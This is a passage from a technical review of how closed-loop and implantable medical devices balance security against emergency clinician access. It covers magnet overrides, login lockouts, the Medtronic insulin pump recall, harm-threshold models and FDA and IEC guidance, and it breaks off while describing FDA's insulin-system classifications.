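The mildest response is to reject the command and keep working. In *Medical Device Product Security*, Schiestl, Hoyme and Aerts describe tests in which engineers send a device malformed messages. A well-designed device rejects them and continues to work normally, but others may crash.

After repeated failed logins, a device can lock its settings for a while. Schiestl and colleagues give the example of a system that locks an account for 15 minutes after ten failed logins in a row. This makes guessing a password much slower, but it also lets someone who doesn't know the password lock out a nurse who does, and 15 minutes can be too long in an emergency. A device with such a lockout therefore needs a second means of access that failed logins cannot block.

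An alarm can bring someone to check on the patient, and a log helps the hospital or manufacturer find out later what happened, but neither blocks access to the device. People would soon ignore an alarm that sounded for every stray radio message.

Failed access attempts alone do not justify changing the treatment, which is the most drastic response. An insulin pump that has refused ten commands is still running on the settings its user chose. If it stopped delivering insulin whenever it detected a possible intrusion, someone who could not log in could still cut off the patient's treatment by triggering that response. If a possible intrusion could put a pacemaker into a latched state like Boston Scientific's Safety Mode, a false alarm would lead to surgery. Designers should therefore keep the lock on commands separate from the controls that start and stop treatment.

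Changing mode makes sense once an intruder has altered something the treatment depends on, such as a setting or a sensor reading. If a setting was altered, the device can return to the last settings an authorised person approved. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* describes laboratory tests in which false glucose readings caused an insulin system to give a larger dose. A lock on commands would not have prevented this, because nobody gave the pump a command. The safer response is to stop using the readings and return to the preset basal rate. A learned controller that adapts to its patient might also have to discard what it learned from the false readings.

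An implant uses energy even when it refuses a command. James and colleagues note that an implant's battery has to last 5 to 15 years and that demanding security checks can drain it. An attacker could therefore shorten the battery's life without gaining access. A simple first check that rejects most invalid requests would reduce the drain.

### Five ways to let a clinician in

James and colleagues describe emergency routes by what triggers them, how soon the clinician can do something useful, what they permit, and how easily the device can return to a safe state afterwards. They sort the known routes into five groups. They did not time any of the routes, so the speeds in this table are inferred from their descriptions. Some of the risk entries are also inferred from those descriptions.

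| Way in | Speed | What it permits | How it fails | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet or close proximity | Seconds | A preset emergency mode or simplified programming | Anyone close enough can use it, even by accident | Patient |
| Break-glass credentials | Fast if staff have the code | Wider access than usual, with a log | Staff cannot find or remember the code, or it leaks | Clinician who uses it |
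| External mediator, a separate unit that checks users and passes on commands | Fast if the unit is present and working | Whatever the unit's rules allow | A missing or broken unit can shut everyone out | Patient, and the hospital that maintains the unit |
| Manufacturer authorisation | Slowest, because staff need to reach the company | Precise, traceable changes | No connection, or no answer in time | Manufacturer for the decision, patient for the delay |
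| Context-based access | Immediate if the device recognises the emergency | Open access while the emergency lasts | The device misses an emergency or detects a false one | Patient, who depends on an algorithm that staff cannot inspect |

Engineers can make proximity harder to fake. In distance bounding, the implant sends a radio message and measures how long the reply takes. The distance to the other unit is

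d = c × (t_total − t_processing) / 2

Here c is the speed of radio waves, t_total is the time until the reply arrives, and t_processing is the time the other unit takes to answer. Radio waves travel about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so if the signals spend 20 nanoseconds in the air, out and back, the unit is 3 metres away. An error of 10 nanoseconds in the processing time would shift that result by 1.5 metres, so the method needs very precise timing.

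Another method derives a key from the patient's heartbeat. The implant and a programmer touching the patient each measure the heartbeat and turn it into a key, and the implant accepts commands if the two keys match closely enough. This could fail in an emergency. For example, a programmer that reads the pulse through the skin would get no usable signal during a cardiac arrest. Both methods also confirm only that someone is close to the patient, not that the person is a clinician.

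Break-glass access gives better accountability, because the log records who used it. But staff may need the emergency code only once in several years, and James and colleagues expect people under stress to make mistakes with credentials they rarely use. An implant's code can also become known while the implant is still in use. Schiestl and colleagues suggest relaxing the login for ordinary users in an emergency while keeping it for administrators. A nurse could then change an infusion rate without a password but could not alter the pump's software.

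According to James and colleagues, mediators often fail by denying access. *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators* (Denning, Borning and colleagues, 2010) describes a wristband that fails by allowing it. While the patient wears the wristband, the implant accepts only approved programmers. If someone removes the wristband or an accident destroys it, the implant accepts any programmer. Emergency staff need no code, but a patient who forgets to wear or charge the wristband has no protection.

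Manufacturer authorisation is better suited to a fault that can wait until the next day. Context-based access avoids the wait by having the device detect the emergency itself, perhaps from the patient's heart rhythm, posture and location. These signs are least reliable in unusual emergencies. A learned classifier might interpret them better than fixed rules, but staff would be locked out if it missed the emergency.

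### Does stronger security slow emergency care?

James and colleagues argue that it eventually does. They describe each way in by three values:

M = (S₁, S₂, S₃)

S₁ is the strength of the security, S₂ is the time staff need to intervene successfully, and S₃ is how clearly the records show who did what. They claim that for every known type of access, strengthening security beyond some threshold slows emergency intervention.

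They call this a testable property, but they give no unit for security strength, no value for the threshold and no timings. Without a stated threshold, the claim is hard to disprove, because an experiment that found no delay might have tested security below the threshold.

The claim is more convincing for security measures that give people extra work. If staff need two minutes to fetch the right programmer, an automatic check that takes one second adds less than 1% to the delay, however strong its encryption. A ten-minute call to the manufacturer would make the delay six times as long. Implants have weak processors, which limits how complex an automatic check can be, but a well-designed one might improve security while adding almost no delay.

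Average access times could hide the worst failures. If an automatic check wrongly rejects one programmer in 100, 99 teams lose a second and one team cannot get in. A useful experiment would randomly assign emergency teams to different access systems in a simulator, sometimes with the code missing or the mediator broken. It would record how many teams acted within the time the patient had and how many chose the wrong setting.

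James and colleagues also argue that in an emergency, blocking access may be more dangerous than allowing it, because the patient needs help immediately and an attack at that moment is unlikely. Their argument depends on how often emergencies and attacks occur, which they did not estimate.

### The magnet as a limited override

James and colleagues consider highly skilled attackers a smaller threat than mistakes by stressed staff and security that becomes outdated over decades. An emergency route that permits only a few actions limits the harm from both mistakes and attacks. The oldest example is the magnet that staff place on the skin over a pacemaker or defibrillator.

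A magnet usually makes a pacemaker pace at a steady rate and ignore signals that might otherwise stop it. That rate falls as the battery wears down. In a defibrillator, a magnet usually suspends shocks and leaves pacing unchanged. It cannot reprogram either device, and removing it normally restores the previous settings. *Perioperative Management of Patients with Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Özkartal, Demarchi and colleagues, 2022) reviews how the response varies between makers.

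| Maker | Pacemaker | Defibrillator |
|---|---|---|
| Abbott | 100 beats per minute, after up to 5 seconds; doctors can turn the response off | Suspends shocks; doctors can turn the response off |
| Biotronik | 90 beats per minute, but only for 10 beats by default | Suspends shocks for up to 8 hours of continuous use |
| Boston Scientific | 100 beats per minute; doctors can turn the response off | Suspends shocks; doctors can turn the response off |
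| Medtronic | 85 beats per minute; no response in the leadless Micra | Suspends shocks |
| MicroPort | 96 beats per minute, with pulses of at least 5 volts | Suspends shocks and strengthens pacing pulses |

These differences can be dangerous when staff expect every implant to respond the same way. Biotronik's default ten beats last less than seven seconds at 90 beats per minute, so a surgeon relying on the magnet to protect pacing throughout an operation would lose that protection almost immediately. Özkartal and colleagues therefore recommend holding a magnet over a Biotronik pacemaker for 30 seconds before surgery to see whether steady pacing continues.

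Biotronik's eight-hour limit in defibrillators restores protection if staff forget to remove the magnet, but it could also bring back unwanted shocks during a very long operation or in intensive care. Staff can prevent this by lifting the magnet for a few seconds before the eight hours are up, which restarts the timer.

A magnet may also do too little. Some patients depend on their defibrillator for pacing, and in most models a magnet doesn't stop electrical noise from interrupting it. Özkartal and colleagues cite a study that found interference in 47% of operations within 15 cm of the implant, 7% of abdominal and pelvic operations, and none of those below the pelvis. If such a patient is at risk of interference, staff need to reprogram the defibrillator and remember to change it back afterward, whereas a magnet's effect ends when they lift it off.

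Any strong enough magnetic field can trigger an implant's magnet response, whether or not a clinician intended it. Fukuoka, Sakurai and colleagues (2026), in *In Vitro Assessment of 3T MRI Effects*, put 58 devices removed from patients into salt water and took them into a room with an MRI scanner. With the protective MRI mode off, the magnet response occurred in 16 of 31 pacemakers when set to pace steadily and in 18 of them when set to pace on demand. Boston Scientific's pacemakers responded at about 1 to 5 millitesla, Biotronik's at about 5, and MicroPort's at 10 to 40. The scanner's main field was 3,000 millitesla, so a pacemaker could respond well before it reached the scanner.

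Magnets in phones, headphones and other consumer products can also produce a few millitesla at very close range. Fukuoka and colleagues did not test these products, so how often this happens in daily life cannot be inferred from their results. Distance protects well because the field of a small magnet falls roughly with the cube of the distance. A magnet that produces 40 millitesla at 1 cm would produce about 5 at 2 cm and 1.5 at 3 cm. The greatest danger would be a magnet that stays over a defibrillator, for example in a breast pocket, and suspends shocks without the patient noticing.

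A less sensitive implant would respond to fewer stray magnets but would be harder for staff to trigger on purpose. The Micra has no magnet response, which prevents accidental activation but also means that staff without a programmer cannot use a magnet override.

An insulin pump with a learned controller could have a similar override, such as a physical switch that ends automatic control and starts the preset basal rate. Anyone at the bedside could use it, and it could not raise the dose above that rate. But emergency staff could rely on the switch only if it worked the same way on every manufacturer's pump.

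### The insulin pumps that patients wanted to keep open

On 27 June 2019, FDA warned that someone nearby could connect wirelessly to certain old Medtronic insulin pumps and change their settings. The recalled pumps were the MiniMed 508 and models in the Paradigm series, according to FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019). An intruder could cause low blood glucose by delivering too much insulin, or ketoacidosis by stopping delivery, according to ECRI's *Medtronic—Various MiniMed Insulin Pumps* (2019). Medtronic could not update the pumps, so FDA advised patients to switch to newer ones. ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019) reports that about 4,000 people in the United States were potentially affected.

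Some patients wanted these pumps because the same weakness let them connect the pump to their own software, which read a glucose sensor and adjusted the insulin automatically. *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* dates the growth of this movement to 2013, when patients and families frustrated by slow development and approval began writing software together online. One of them, Dana Lewis, had a working closed-loop system by December 2014, more than two years before the MiniMed 670G went on sale, according to proto.life (2018).

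People still wanted the old pumps after production ended. Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019) describes a Texas IT worker who had a new pump under warranty at home but was searching Craigslist for a discontinued Medtronic model. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *People are hacking diabetes pumps* reports that some users did not want to return their pumps after the recall.

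AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019) notes that FDA knew of no confirmed injuries from the weakness. David Klonoff wrote in *Hospital Diabetes Meeting 2020* (2020) that nobody had reported patient harm from a security breach of any diabetes device. However, some attacks might go unrecognised because they could look like ordinary dosing mistakes. An official quoted in 24x7 Magazine still considered the risk significant if nobody addressed the weakness.

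The patients' own systems carried risks too. The FDA warned against them in 2019 after a user had an accidental insulin overdose, according to Medical Xpress (2019). The same article quotes a clinician who could not take the same legal responsibility for a hacked pump as for an approved device, and told patients so.

In a German study, *Survey about do-it-yourself closed loop systems in the treatment of diabetes*, 46 of 58 users reported better sleep or safety at night, fewer interactions with the system and better management of their diabetes. People who build their own system and answer a survey about it are likely to be enthusiasts, so this figure probably overstates the benefit for other patients. None of these sources compares people who kept the recalled pumps with people who replaced them, so it is unclear whether the recall prevented more harm than it caused.

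The old pumps could not distinguish commands sent by software their owner had chosen from commands sent by a stranger. A pump could do so by requiring the owner to approve each new controller by pressing a button on the pump. Patients could then keep using the interface, while anyone who never touches the pump would be locked out. The owner's approval would not show whether the software was safe, so the pump would still need its own dose limits.

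Repairing a security weakness can carry its own risk. An update to Abbott pacemakers could temporarily change how they paced the heart. Alexander and colleagues, quoted in Cardiovascular Business, wrote that doctors found it hard to advise patients because the weakness had caused no known injuries, while the update carried a small but real risk.

### What patients and clinicians prefer

Denning and colleagues (2010) showed mock-ups of eight security systems to 13 patients with pacemakers or defibrillators and could classify the preferences of 11. Denning, Kramer and colleagues (2014, *CPS*) later presented six concepts to 24 people, mostly doctors and nurses.

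| Way in | Patients who liked it | Patients who disliked it | Clinicians and others who liked it | Clinicians and others who disliked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wristband with safety alarms; removing it opens access | 45% | 27% | 58% | 17% |
| Equipment held against the body | 27% | 0% | 38% | 25% |
| Implant that detects an emergency | 27% | 18% | 38% | 42% |
| Password on a medical bracelet | 0% | 27% | 29% | 46% |
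| Password tattoo visible under ultraviolet light | 18% | 27% | 17% | 54% |
| Central password database | Not asked | Not asked | 38% | 21% |

The most popular choice in both groups was a wristband that also warned of strong magnets and called an ambulance in a cardiac emergency. Security was probably not the main reason patients liked it, since none of them liked a plain wristband that only controlled access. Clinicians liked being able to open access by removing the wristband, but some noted that emergency crews would need training to do so.

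Patients and clinicians both had doubts about an implant that opens access when it detects an emergency. Patients disliked that it changed modes without telling them, and some wanted a manual override. Clinicians doubted that it would recognise emergencies correctly, and one pointed out that existing devices misjudge some heart rhythms. A detector based on machine learning would need the trust of both groups, and greater accuracy alone would not resolve the patients' complaint about silent changes.

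Some objections concerned how a system made patients feel rather than how well it worked. One Jewish patient associated the tattoo with concentration camps and said a medical bracelet would make them feel like an invalid. A patient who finds a wristband humiliating may not wear it, and would then lose its protection.

No single system suited every patient. Offering a choice between the wristband, the equipment held against the body and the ultraviolet tattoo would have given 9 of the 11 patients at least one option they liked. But emergency staff would then have to work out which system an unconscious patient had, and Denning and colleagues warn that harder-to-use systems can be less safe.

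Ten of 12 patients disagreed that they were concerned about someone changing their implant's settings without permission, and 7 of 10 disagreed that they were concerned about staff being unable to change the settings in an emergency. These samples are too small to represent patients in general. The 2014 study has a similar weakness, since it lists only one emergency physician among its participants.

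In a much larger study, *Beyond Clinical Risk*, Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026) asked 2,666 US adults to imagine that they needed a pacemaker. They could choose an internet-connected model, which doctors could monitor remotely, or an unconnected one with less risk of hacking. About 66% chose the connected model. The share was 74.5% among people told that a hack could expose their data and 59.9% among those told that it could injure them.

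Trust in doctors also made a large difference. In the quarter of participants who trusted doctors most, 76.7% chose the connected pacemaker, compared with 52.0% in the quarter who trusted them least. The choices were hypothetical, and only 6% of participants said they had been prescribed a medical device. The experiment did not ask who should have access in an emergency.

Thompson and colleagues then told participants to assume they had the connected model and someone had found a security weakness in it. They could turn off the connection without surgery but would lose remote monitoring. Participants split almost evenly, with 44.9% likely to turn it off and 44.5% unlikely to. A manufacturer could leave that decision to each patient. Emergency access is harder to personalise, because the staff who need it may never have met the patient.

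## Can the trade-off between blocking and allowing be calculated?

A designer can calculate the trade-off from three quantities: how often override requests are harmful, how much harm results from accepting a harmful request, and how much harm results from refusing one the patient needs. No closed-loop device seems to have measurements of all three. The calculation is still useful because it shows which quantities matter most and how much a wrong guess would change the answer.

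### A simple model of expected harm

Let q be the share of override requests that are harmful, B the average harm from accepting a harmful request, and D the average harm from refusing a needed one. If every request is either harmful or needed, the average harm per request is

allowing everything: qB

blocking everything: (1 − q)D

Blocking does less harm than allowing when

q > D / (B + D)

Suppose, for illustration, that B is 4 and D is 1. The threshold is then 1/5, so blocking is better only if more than 20% of requests are harmful. If B and D were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

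Doctors use the same formula to decide when to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* explains the original version, by Pauker and Kassirer, in which a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above a threshold. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives that threshold as 1/(1 + benefit/harm), where the benefit is to patients with the disease and the harm is to patients without it. The two formulas are identical if blocking is the treatment, B is its benefit and D is its harm.

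The value of q is higher for extreme doses than for doses just over a limit, so a hospital should estimate it separately for each dose range.

### Adding a challenge

A device can also challenge a request, for example by asking for a second person's approval, and then accept it. Suppose the challenge stops a share s of harmful requests and delays each needed one, which does harm c. The average harm is then

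challenging everything: (1 − s)qB + (1 − q)c

The table uses the same illustrative values for B and D, with s = 0.5 and c = 0.05.

| Share of requests that are harmful | Allow | Block | Challenge | Least harmful policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.07 | Allow |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.15 | Challenge |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.44 | Challenge |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.03 | Block |

With these values, the challenge is better than allowing when q is above c/(c + sB), or 2.4%, and better than blocking when q is below (D − c)/(D − c + (1 − s)B), or about 32%.

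The challenge loses this advantage if people ignore it or it takes too long. In the trials of prescribing alerts, requiring only a response stopped almost nothing, while the nearly hard stop delayed some treatments by days. If c were 0.5 instead of 0.05, the expected loss from the challenge would be 0.58 when 5% of requests are harmful, almost three times the loss from allowing everything.

### What measured values would look like

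Prescribing alerts give rough estimates of q and B, though they follow fixed rules and concern drug orders rather than device commands. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers examined 496 overridden drug-interaction alerts in primary care and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 31.8% could serve as an estimate of q. With the illustrative harms above, the expected harm per request would be 0.68 for blocking and 0.67 for the challenge, so a small error in q would change which policy was better. The estimate is also probably too high for the average doctor, because the study sampled only the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

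Inappropriate overrides don't always cause harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* cites a study that found 16.5 actual and potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. B therefore has to be an average over all inappropriate overrides, including the many with no ill effect. The simple model also treats accepting a needed request as harmless, which these figures contradict.

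The difference in event rates between inappropriate and appropriate overrides varied with the type of alert. For drugs that are risky in kidney disease, there were 30.8 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and none after appropriate ones. For dose alerts, there were 17.6 events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 11.1 per 100 appropriate ones. A hospital that used one value of B for every alert would block too many doses or too few drugs that are risky in kidney disease.

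D varies too, especially with urgency. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, several emergency departments reported that mandatory pharmacist approval had dangerously delayed treatment. They then allowed emergency overrides and kept pharmacist review for cases that could wait.

The patients who prompt unusual requests may also have the most to lose from a refusal. Suppose D is 1 for most patients but 6 for someone in severe shock. The threshold for blocking rises from 20% to 60%, so a request with a 30% chance of being harmful should be allowed for the patient in shock but blocked for the others. A learned controller could in principle estimate both the probability and the harm for each request, but it would need to get both right.

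### A model of logging in to an infusion controller

Gadala, Strigini and Fujdiak (2022), in *Authentication for Operators of Critical Medical Devices*, built a more detailed model for a real design problem. A manufacturer was extending a monitor of blood pressure and muscle response to control an infusion pump. Clinicians would enter an initial dose and target values, and the device would adjust the drugs to keep the readings within the targets. The question was whether clinicians should have to log in, and if so, how.

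Gadala and colleagues identified four ways in which the login decision could harm a patient:

- **Malicious use.** An attacker changes the dose, tampers with the alarms, or makes the device refuse legitimate users.
- **Accidental use.** A senior clinician's card logs in automatically because they are standing nearby, and the device accepts a junior colleague's slip.
- **False rejection.** The device refuses a legitimate user, for example because the card reader fails.
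- **Lost concentration.** Logging in distracts the clinician from the patient.

A login can prevent only some malicious and accidental uses. It also risks false rejection, adds distractions, and gives an attacker a new way to shut clinicians out. Gadala and colleagues therefore kept "no authentication" as an option. They excluded passwords as too slow and disruptive, so the other options were a smart card that the clinician taps on the device and continuous recognition of a card or voice within a few metres.

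The model covers one kind of attack, in which someone waits until the clinician is not using the device, walks up to it and enters a harmful command. The attacker either has a stolen card or acts before the clinician's login expires. Gadala and colleagues set the model in an intensive care unit because operating rooms are harder for outsiders to enter and the same staff usually stay throughout an operation.

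They used a stochastic activity network, a type of model in which events happen after random delays and change what can happen next. Each task goes through these steps:

1. A patient needs something done on the device.
2. A clinician becomes free to do it.
3. The clinician tries to log in, and either succeeds, tries again or gives up.
4. The clinician works until the task is finished or the login expires.
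5. If the task is not finished within a time limit, the patient may be harmed.

Attackers can arrive between tasks. The model estimates how many tasks fail, how many harm the patient and how many attacks succeed. It doesn't depend on how the controller calculates a dose, so the method would work equally well for a learned controller.

### How false rejections add up

In the model, failed tasks and patient harm both rise with the false rejection rate. A clinician can try again, but each attempt takes time the patient may not have.

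The failure rate strongly affects the chance that repeated attempts will all fail. In a simplified model where each attempt fails independently with probability r, the chance of three failures in a row is r³, which is 0.1% when r is 10% but 12.5% when r is 50%. Real failures are often not independent. A broken card reader, for example, will reject every attempt, so some complete lockouts can occur even when the average failure rate is low.

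Laboratory tests may also understate the rate of false lockouts. *Continuous Face Authentication on Mobile and Desktop Platforms* (2026) tested software that keeps checking a phone user's face. The software wrongly locked out the real user in none of the controlled mobile recordings but in 27 of 121 recordings of natural use (22.3%). Many of these lockouts happened when a hand, food or headwear covered part of the face, or when the face was out of view. A looser setting cut the rate to 8.3%, but an intruder then had an average of 20 seconds before the phone locked, up from 9. The study did not involve medical devices, but surgical masks could make false lockouts even more common in a hospital, and 20 seconds may be long enough to change an infusion rate.

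### How long a login should last

A short login can expire while the clinician is still working or between two tasks, but a long one leaves the device open after the clinician has walked away. Gadala and colleagues varied the expiry time up to 300 seconds. As the expiry time increased, fewer tasks failed because of login problems, but more attacks succeeded. Total harm was lowest over a range of intermediate times.

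Their curves use plausible inputs rather than measured ones, so the position of that range is not a recommendation for any hospital. They suggest replacing the inputs with local measurements, but accept that the rate of attacks may remain a rough guess.

A simpler formula shows how much that guess matters. Let T be the expiry time in seconds, and suppose that harm from interrupted work falls as a/T while harm from intruders rises as bT:

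total harm = a/T + bT

The total is lowest when T = √(a/b). With the illustrative values a = 100 and b = 0.01, the best expiry time is 100 seconds. It would be 50 seconds if attacks were four times as common, and 1,000 seconds if they were a hundredth as common.

Small errors in T add little harm. Setting T at twice its best value raises total harm by only 25%. But a hospital that chose 100 seconds when attacks were 100 times rarer than it assumed would cause about five times as much harm as necessary, almost all of it from interrupted work. If there were no attacks, the best login under this formula would never expire.

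### Unknown attack rates and rare disasters

Attack rates are the weakest input in any of these calculations. Popov argues in *Stochastic modeling of safety and security of the e-Motor, an ASIL-D device* that without credible data on attacks on a new device, analysts should separate the question of which malicious commands would be dangerous from the question of how often anyone will send them. They can use standard hazard analysis to answer the first even if they can't answer the second.

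Another approach is to calculate how common attacks would have to be to justify a policy. If one override request in 10,000 is malicious and the rest are needed, blocking every request is better only if B is at least 9,999 times D. A rule meant to stop attackers therefore has to target them narrowly or burden legitimate users very little.

Some attacks might be that harmful, for example if one command could reach every pump in a hospital. A hospital cannot easily rule them out from experience. Even after 30,000 requests with no attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 10,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

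An average also does not show how harm is spread over time. A model could assign the same expected harm to a hundred patients who need urgent treatment on different days and a hundred who need it in the same hour, even though the hospital can treat all of the first group and may be overwhelmed by the second. A designer can set a separate limit on the chance of a mass failure, so that reductions in everyday delays cannot offset a higher risk of one.

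### When the policy changes the requests

The simple model treats q as fixed, but people change their behaviour in response to a lockout. Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers for *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*. They found entire hospital units sharing one device password, which was taped to the device. One doctor used a dictation system that logged users out after five minutes and took a minute to log back in to. The doctor estimated spending almost an hour and a half of a 14-hour day logging in.

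Workarounds can make a bad policy look justified. Suppose a pump receives 100 override requests, of which 10 are harmful, so q is 10%. If staff find another way to carry out 60 of the needed ones, the pump's log will contain 40 requests, 10 of them harmful. The measured q is now 25%, above the 20% threshold for blocking, although the patients' needs have not changed. A hospital that relies only on the log might tighten the rule and lead staff to work around the pump for more of the needed requests.

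Gadala and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which stricter rules against stolen cards can lead staff to forget or share their cards more often. They left workarounds out of their numerical model and named adding them as the main next step. Kothari, Blythe and colleagues, in *Agent-Based Modeling of User Circumvention of Security*, propose simulating individual users, because designers tend to assume that users follow textbook behaviour, and fieldwork does not support this.

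Such simulations would need data that hardly exist. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a scoping review, found that few studies measured the effects of workarounds, and most only suggested possible effects. None measured a benefit to patient safety, so nobody can say how much harm workarounds prevent by getting treatment to patients sooner.

### Who bears the harm

Adding up harm also assumes that it doesn't matter who suffers it. Refusing an override in an emergency mostly harms the patient. Accepting an override that goes wrong harms the patient too, but it can also lead to a lawsuit against the manufacturer or end a nurse's career.

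Suppose a manufacturer expects little blame for refusals and counts D as 0.2 instead of 1. The threshold for blocking falls from 20% to just under 5%. If 5% of requests were harmful, the device would then block every request, and patients would suffer an average harm of 0.95 per request, compared with 0.20 if it allowed them all. The manufacturer would have calculated correctly, but it would have minimised harm to itself rather than to patients.

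### Keeping safety and security apart

Researchers in other industries have tried to analyse accidents and attacks together. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 14 methods, using a locked door as an example. Most methods combined existing diagrams of faults and attacks. None introduced a new measure of the trade-off between safety and security, and there were no large case studies.

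*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) later filled part of that gap. It calculates a Pareto front for two measures, the attacker's cost and the chance that the system fails. A Pareto front is the set of options in which improving one measure must worsen the other.

In one example, a system has two components, and disabling either one shuts it down. Each component has a 50% chance of being faulty, and an attack, which costs 10, disables it only if it is faulty. An attacker who cannot see the faults must attack both components, at a cost of 20, to have a 75% chance of success. An attacker who can see them has the same chance at a cost of at most 10, because they attack only a faulty component. This could matter for medical devices because a clinician taking over needs to see what has failed, but a device that broadcasts its faults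 by radio might also help an attacker.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg tested the method on a model of an oil pipeline. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) presents a query language for diagrams that combine faults, attacks and defences, and tries it on a smart grid and an aerospace system. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents software that can update the analysis while a drone is in use. The software replaces unknown attack rates with published scores for how likely someone is to exploit each software weakness within a year of its disclosure. Those scores cover attacks anywhere in the world, so they would be a poor guide to the danger to one patient with one pump.

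The closest recent work to the medical problem is *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026). It describes a doctor who logs in to patient records from an ambulance with only a smart card, over unsecured Wi-Fi. A stricter login could delay care, so the system limits what the doctor can do after logging in. The doctor can always open the patient's profile, order tests and change the care plan, but may lose access to appointments and printing. The system cannot tell an attacker from the doctor at this point, so the limits apply to both.

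Alnour and colleagues do not add security risk and lost function together because, they argue, the two have no common scale. Their software finds the smallest loss of function for each level of risk. In another scenario, a doctor in a café reviews test results, and the software offers 16 options. One cuts the risk score by 24% with a loss score of 0.09 out of 1 and leaves every operation available, though with narrower rights to change some records. The strictest cuts the risk score by 88%, but its loss score is 0.86. Administrators can choose an option for each situation in advance, so nobody has to compare them during an emergency.

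These scores rest on expert judgement and can only rank options within a scenario. Alnour and colleagues tested the method on scenarios from healthcare and industrial control systems, not on a closed-loop medical device. Such a device could use the method with its own list of protected operations, such as stopping an infusion or switching to manual control. If the device never refuses these operations, nobody has to estimate how much harm refusing them would do. But if administrators leave an operation off the list by mistake, the device may refuse it in an emergency that calls for it.

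## What do regulators and standards require?

US law sets binding requirements for how insulin pumps and their controllers handle a lost connection. For most other closed-loop devices, detailed advice on fallback and takeover is voluntary, and manufacturers can use another approach if it satisfies general medical device law.

### FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices

FDA's 2023 guidance covers closed-loop devices in general. Parts of it may also apply to pacemakers and other implants, but FDA warns that implants raise further questions, such as how automatic control performs over years of use.

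FDA recommends that nothing impede a user from safely taking over treatment while a device is in a fallback mode. If the mode depends on the user doing something, designers should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls. A two-minute login would be hard to reconcile with this advice if the patient could be harmed within one minute.

The word "safely" allows some refusals, such as blocking a tenfold overdose. The recommendation also applies only after automatic control has stopped. It doesn't settle whether a clinician should be able to overrule a controller that is working normally, or whether an insulin system must offer manual correction doses.

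Before automatic control starts, the device should have enough information about the patient. FDA calls this information the entrance criteria. For an insulin system, it might include a recent glucose reading and a record of insulin given in the last few hours. When automatic control ends, the device should give the user the information they need to manage the patient.

FDA also suggests limits on what the controller can deliver:

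- a minimum and maximum rate
- a maximum total over time, counting drug that the body has not yet responded to
- a maximum speed of change
- a maximum distance above or below the target.

A controller that mixes anaesthetic gases should never deliver less than 21% oxygen, roughly the share in ordinary air. Limits like this restrict the algorithm, but FDA does not specify whether a clinician should be able to go outside them.

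The device should keep a log of its settings, mode changes, user inputs and the number of times clinicians intervened. Investigators can use the log to find the cause of an injury. If the log records the time of each event, it could also show how long users take to respond after the device enters fallback, which published studies rarely measure.

Manufacturers should test fallback modes with users to verify that users understand how the device enters and leaves each mode and can carry out any tasks the mode requires of them. FDA also recommends recording what users do when faults occur during clinical studies, because some mistakes with automation appear only in real use.

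FDA changed some of its advice on faults in response to industry comments. GE asked it to cover gradual loss of sensor calibration, and Medtronic asked it to cover sensor failure (Al-Faruque, 2023, *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback*). FDA added both and advised that some devices may need to monitor their sensors and switch to a backup sensor or fallback mode.

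The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning, but the advice on fallback still applies to a learned controller. FDA asks manufacturers to describe such a controller's model and training, show that its data represent the intended patients, and discuss the design and test plan with the agency. FDA leaves for these discussions the question of how the controller should recognise a patient unlike those in its training data.

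### The closed-loop standard, IEC 60601-1-10

Much of FDA's advice refers to IEC 60601-1-10, a standard for closed-loop controllers from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It belongs to a larger family of standards for electrical medical equipment. FDA recommends that manufacturers follow its development procedures or an equivalent method, and cites these clauses of the 2020 edition:

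| Clause | Subject | What FDA uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| 3.11 | Definition of fallback mode | The mode a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault |
| 4 | General requirements | Identifying hazards |
| 6.1 | Usability | Designing the user interface |
| 6.2 | Alarm systems | Warning users of hazardous situations |
| 6.3 | Logging | Recording the controller's variables |
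| 8.2.2.3 | Fallback mode | Designing the response to a fault |
| 8.2.2.6 | System responses | Specifying how quickly and steadily the device reaches its target |
| 8.2.3.2 | Disturbance analysis | Identifying what could upset control |

The clauses on responses and disturbances matter for fallback because they define normal performance. Suppose a blood-pressure controller has a target of 65 mmHg, and its specification allows an overshoot of 5 mmHg. If pressure reaches 75 mmHg after another drug takes effect, the device is outside its specification even though every component works. Designers can use such limits to decide when automatic control should end.

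### Binding rules for insulin systems

In the United States, a new type of medical device normally starts in class III, which has the strictest approval process. FDA can move it to class II only if it meets a list of requirements called special controls.

In 2019 FDA classified two parts of an insulin system after the manufacturer, Tandem, applied. FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) covers pumps that can take commands from a separate controller. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) covers software that calculates doses from glucose readings and sends commands to such a pump.

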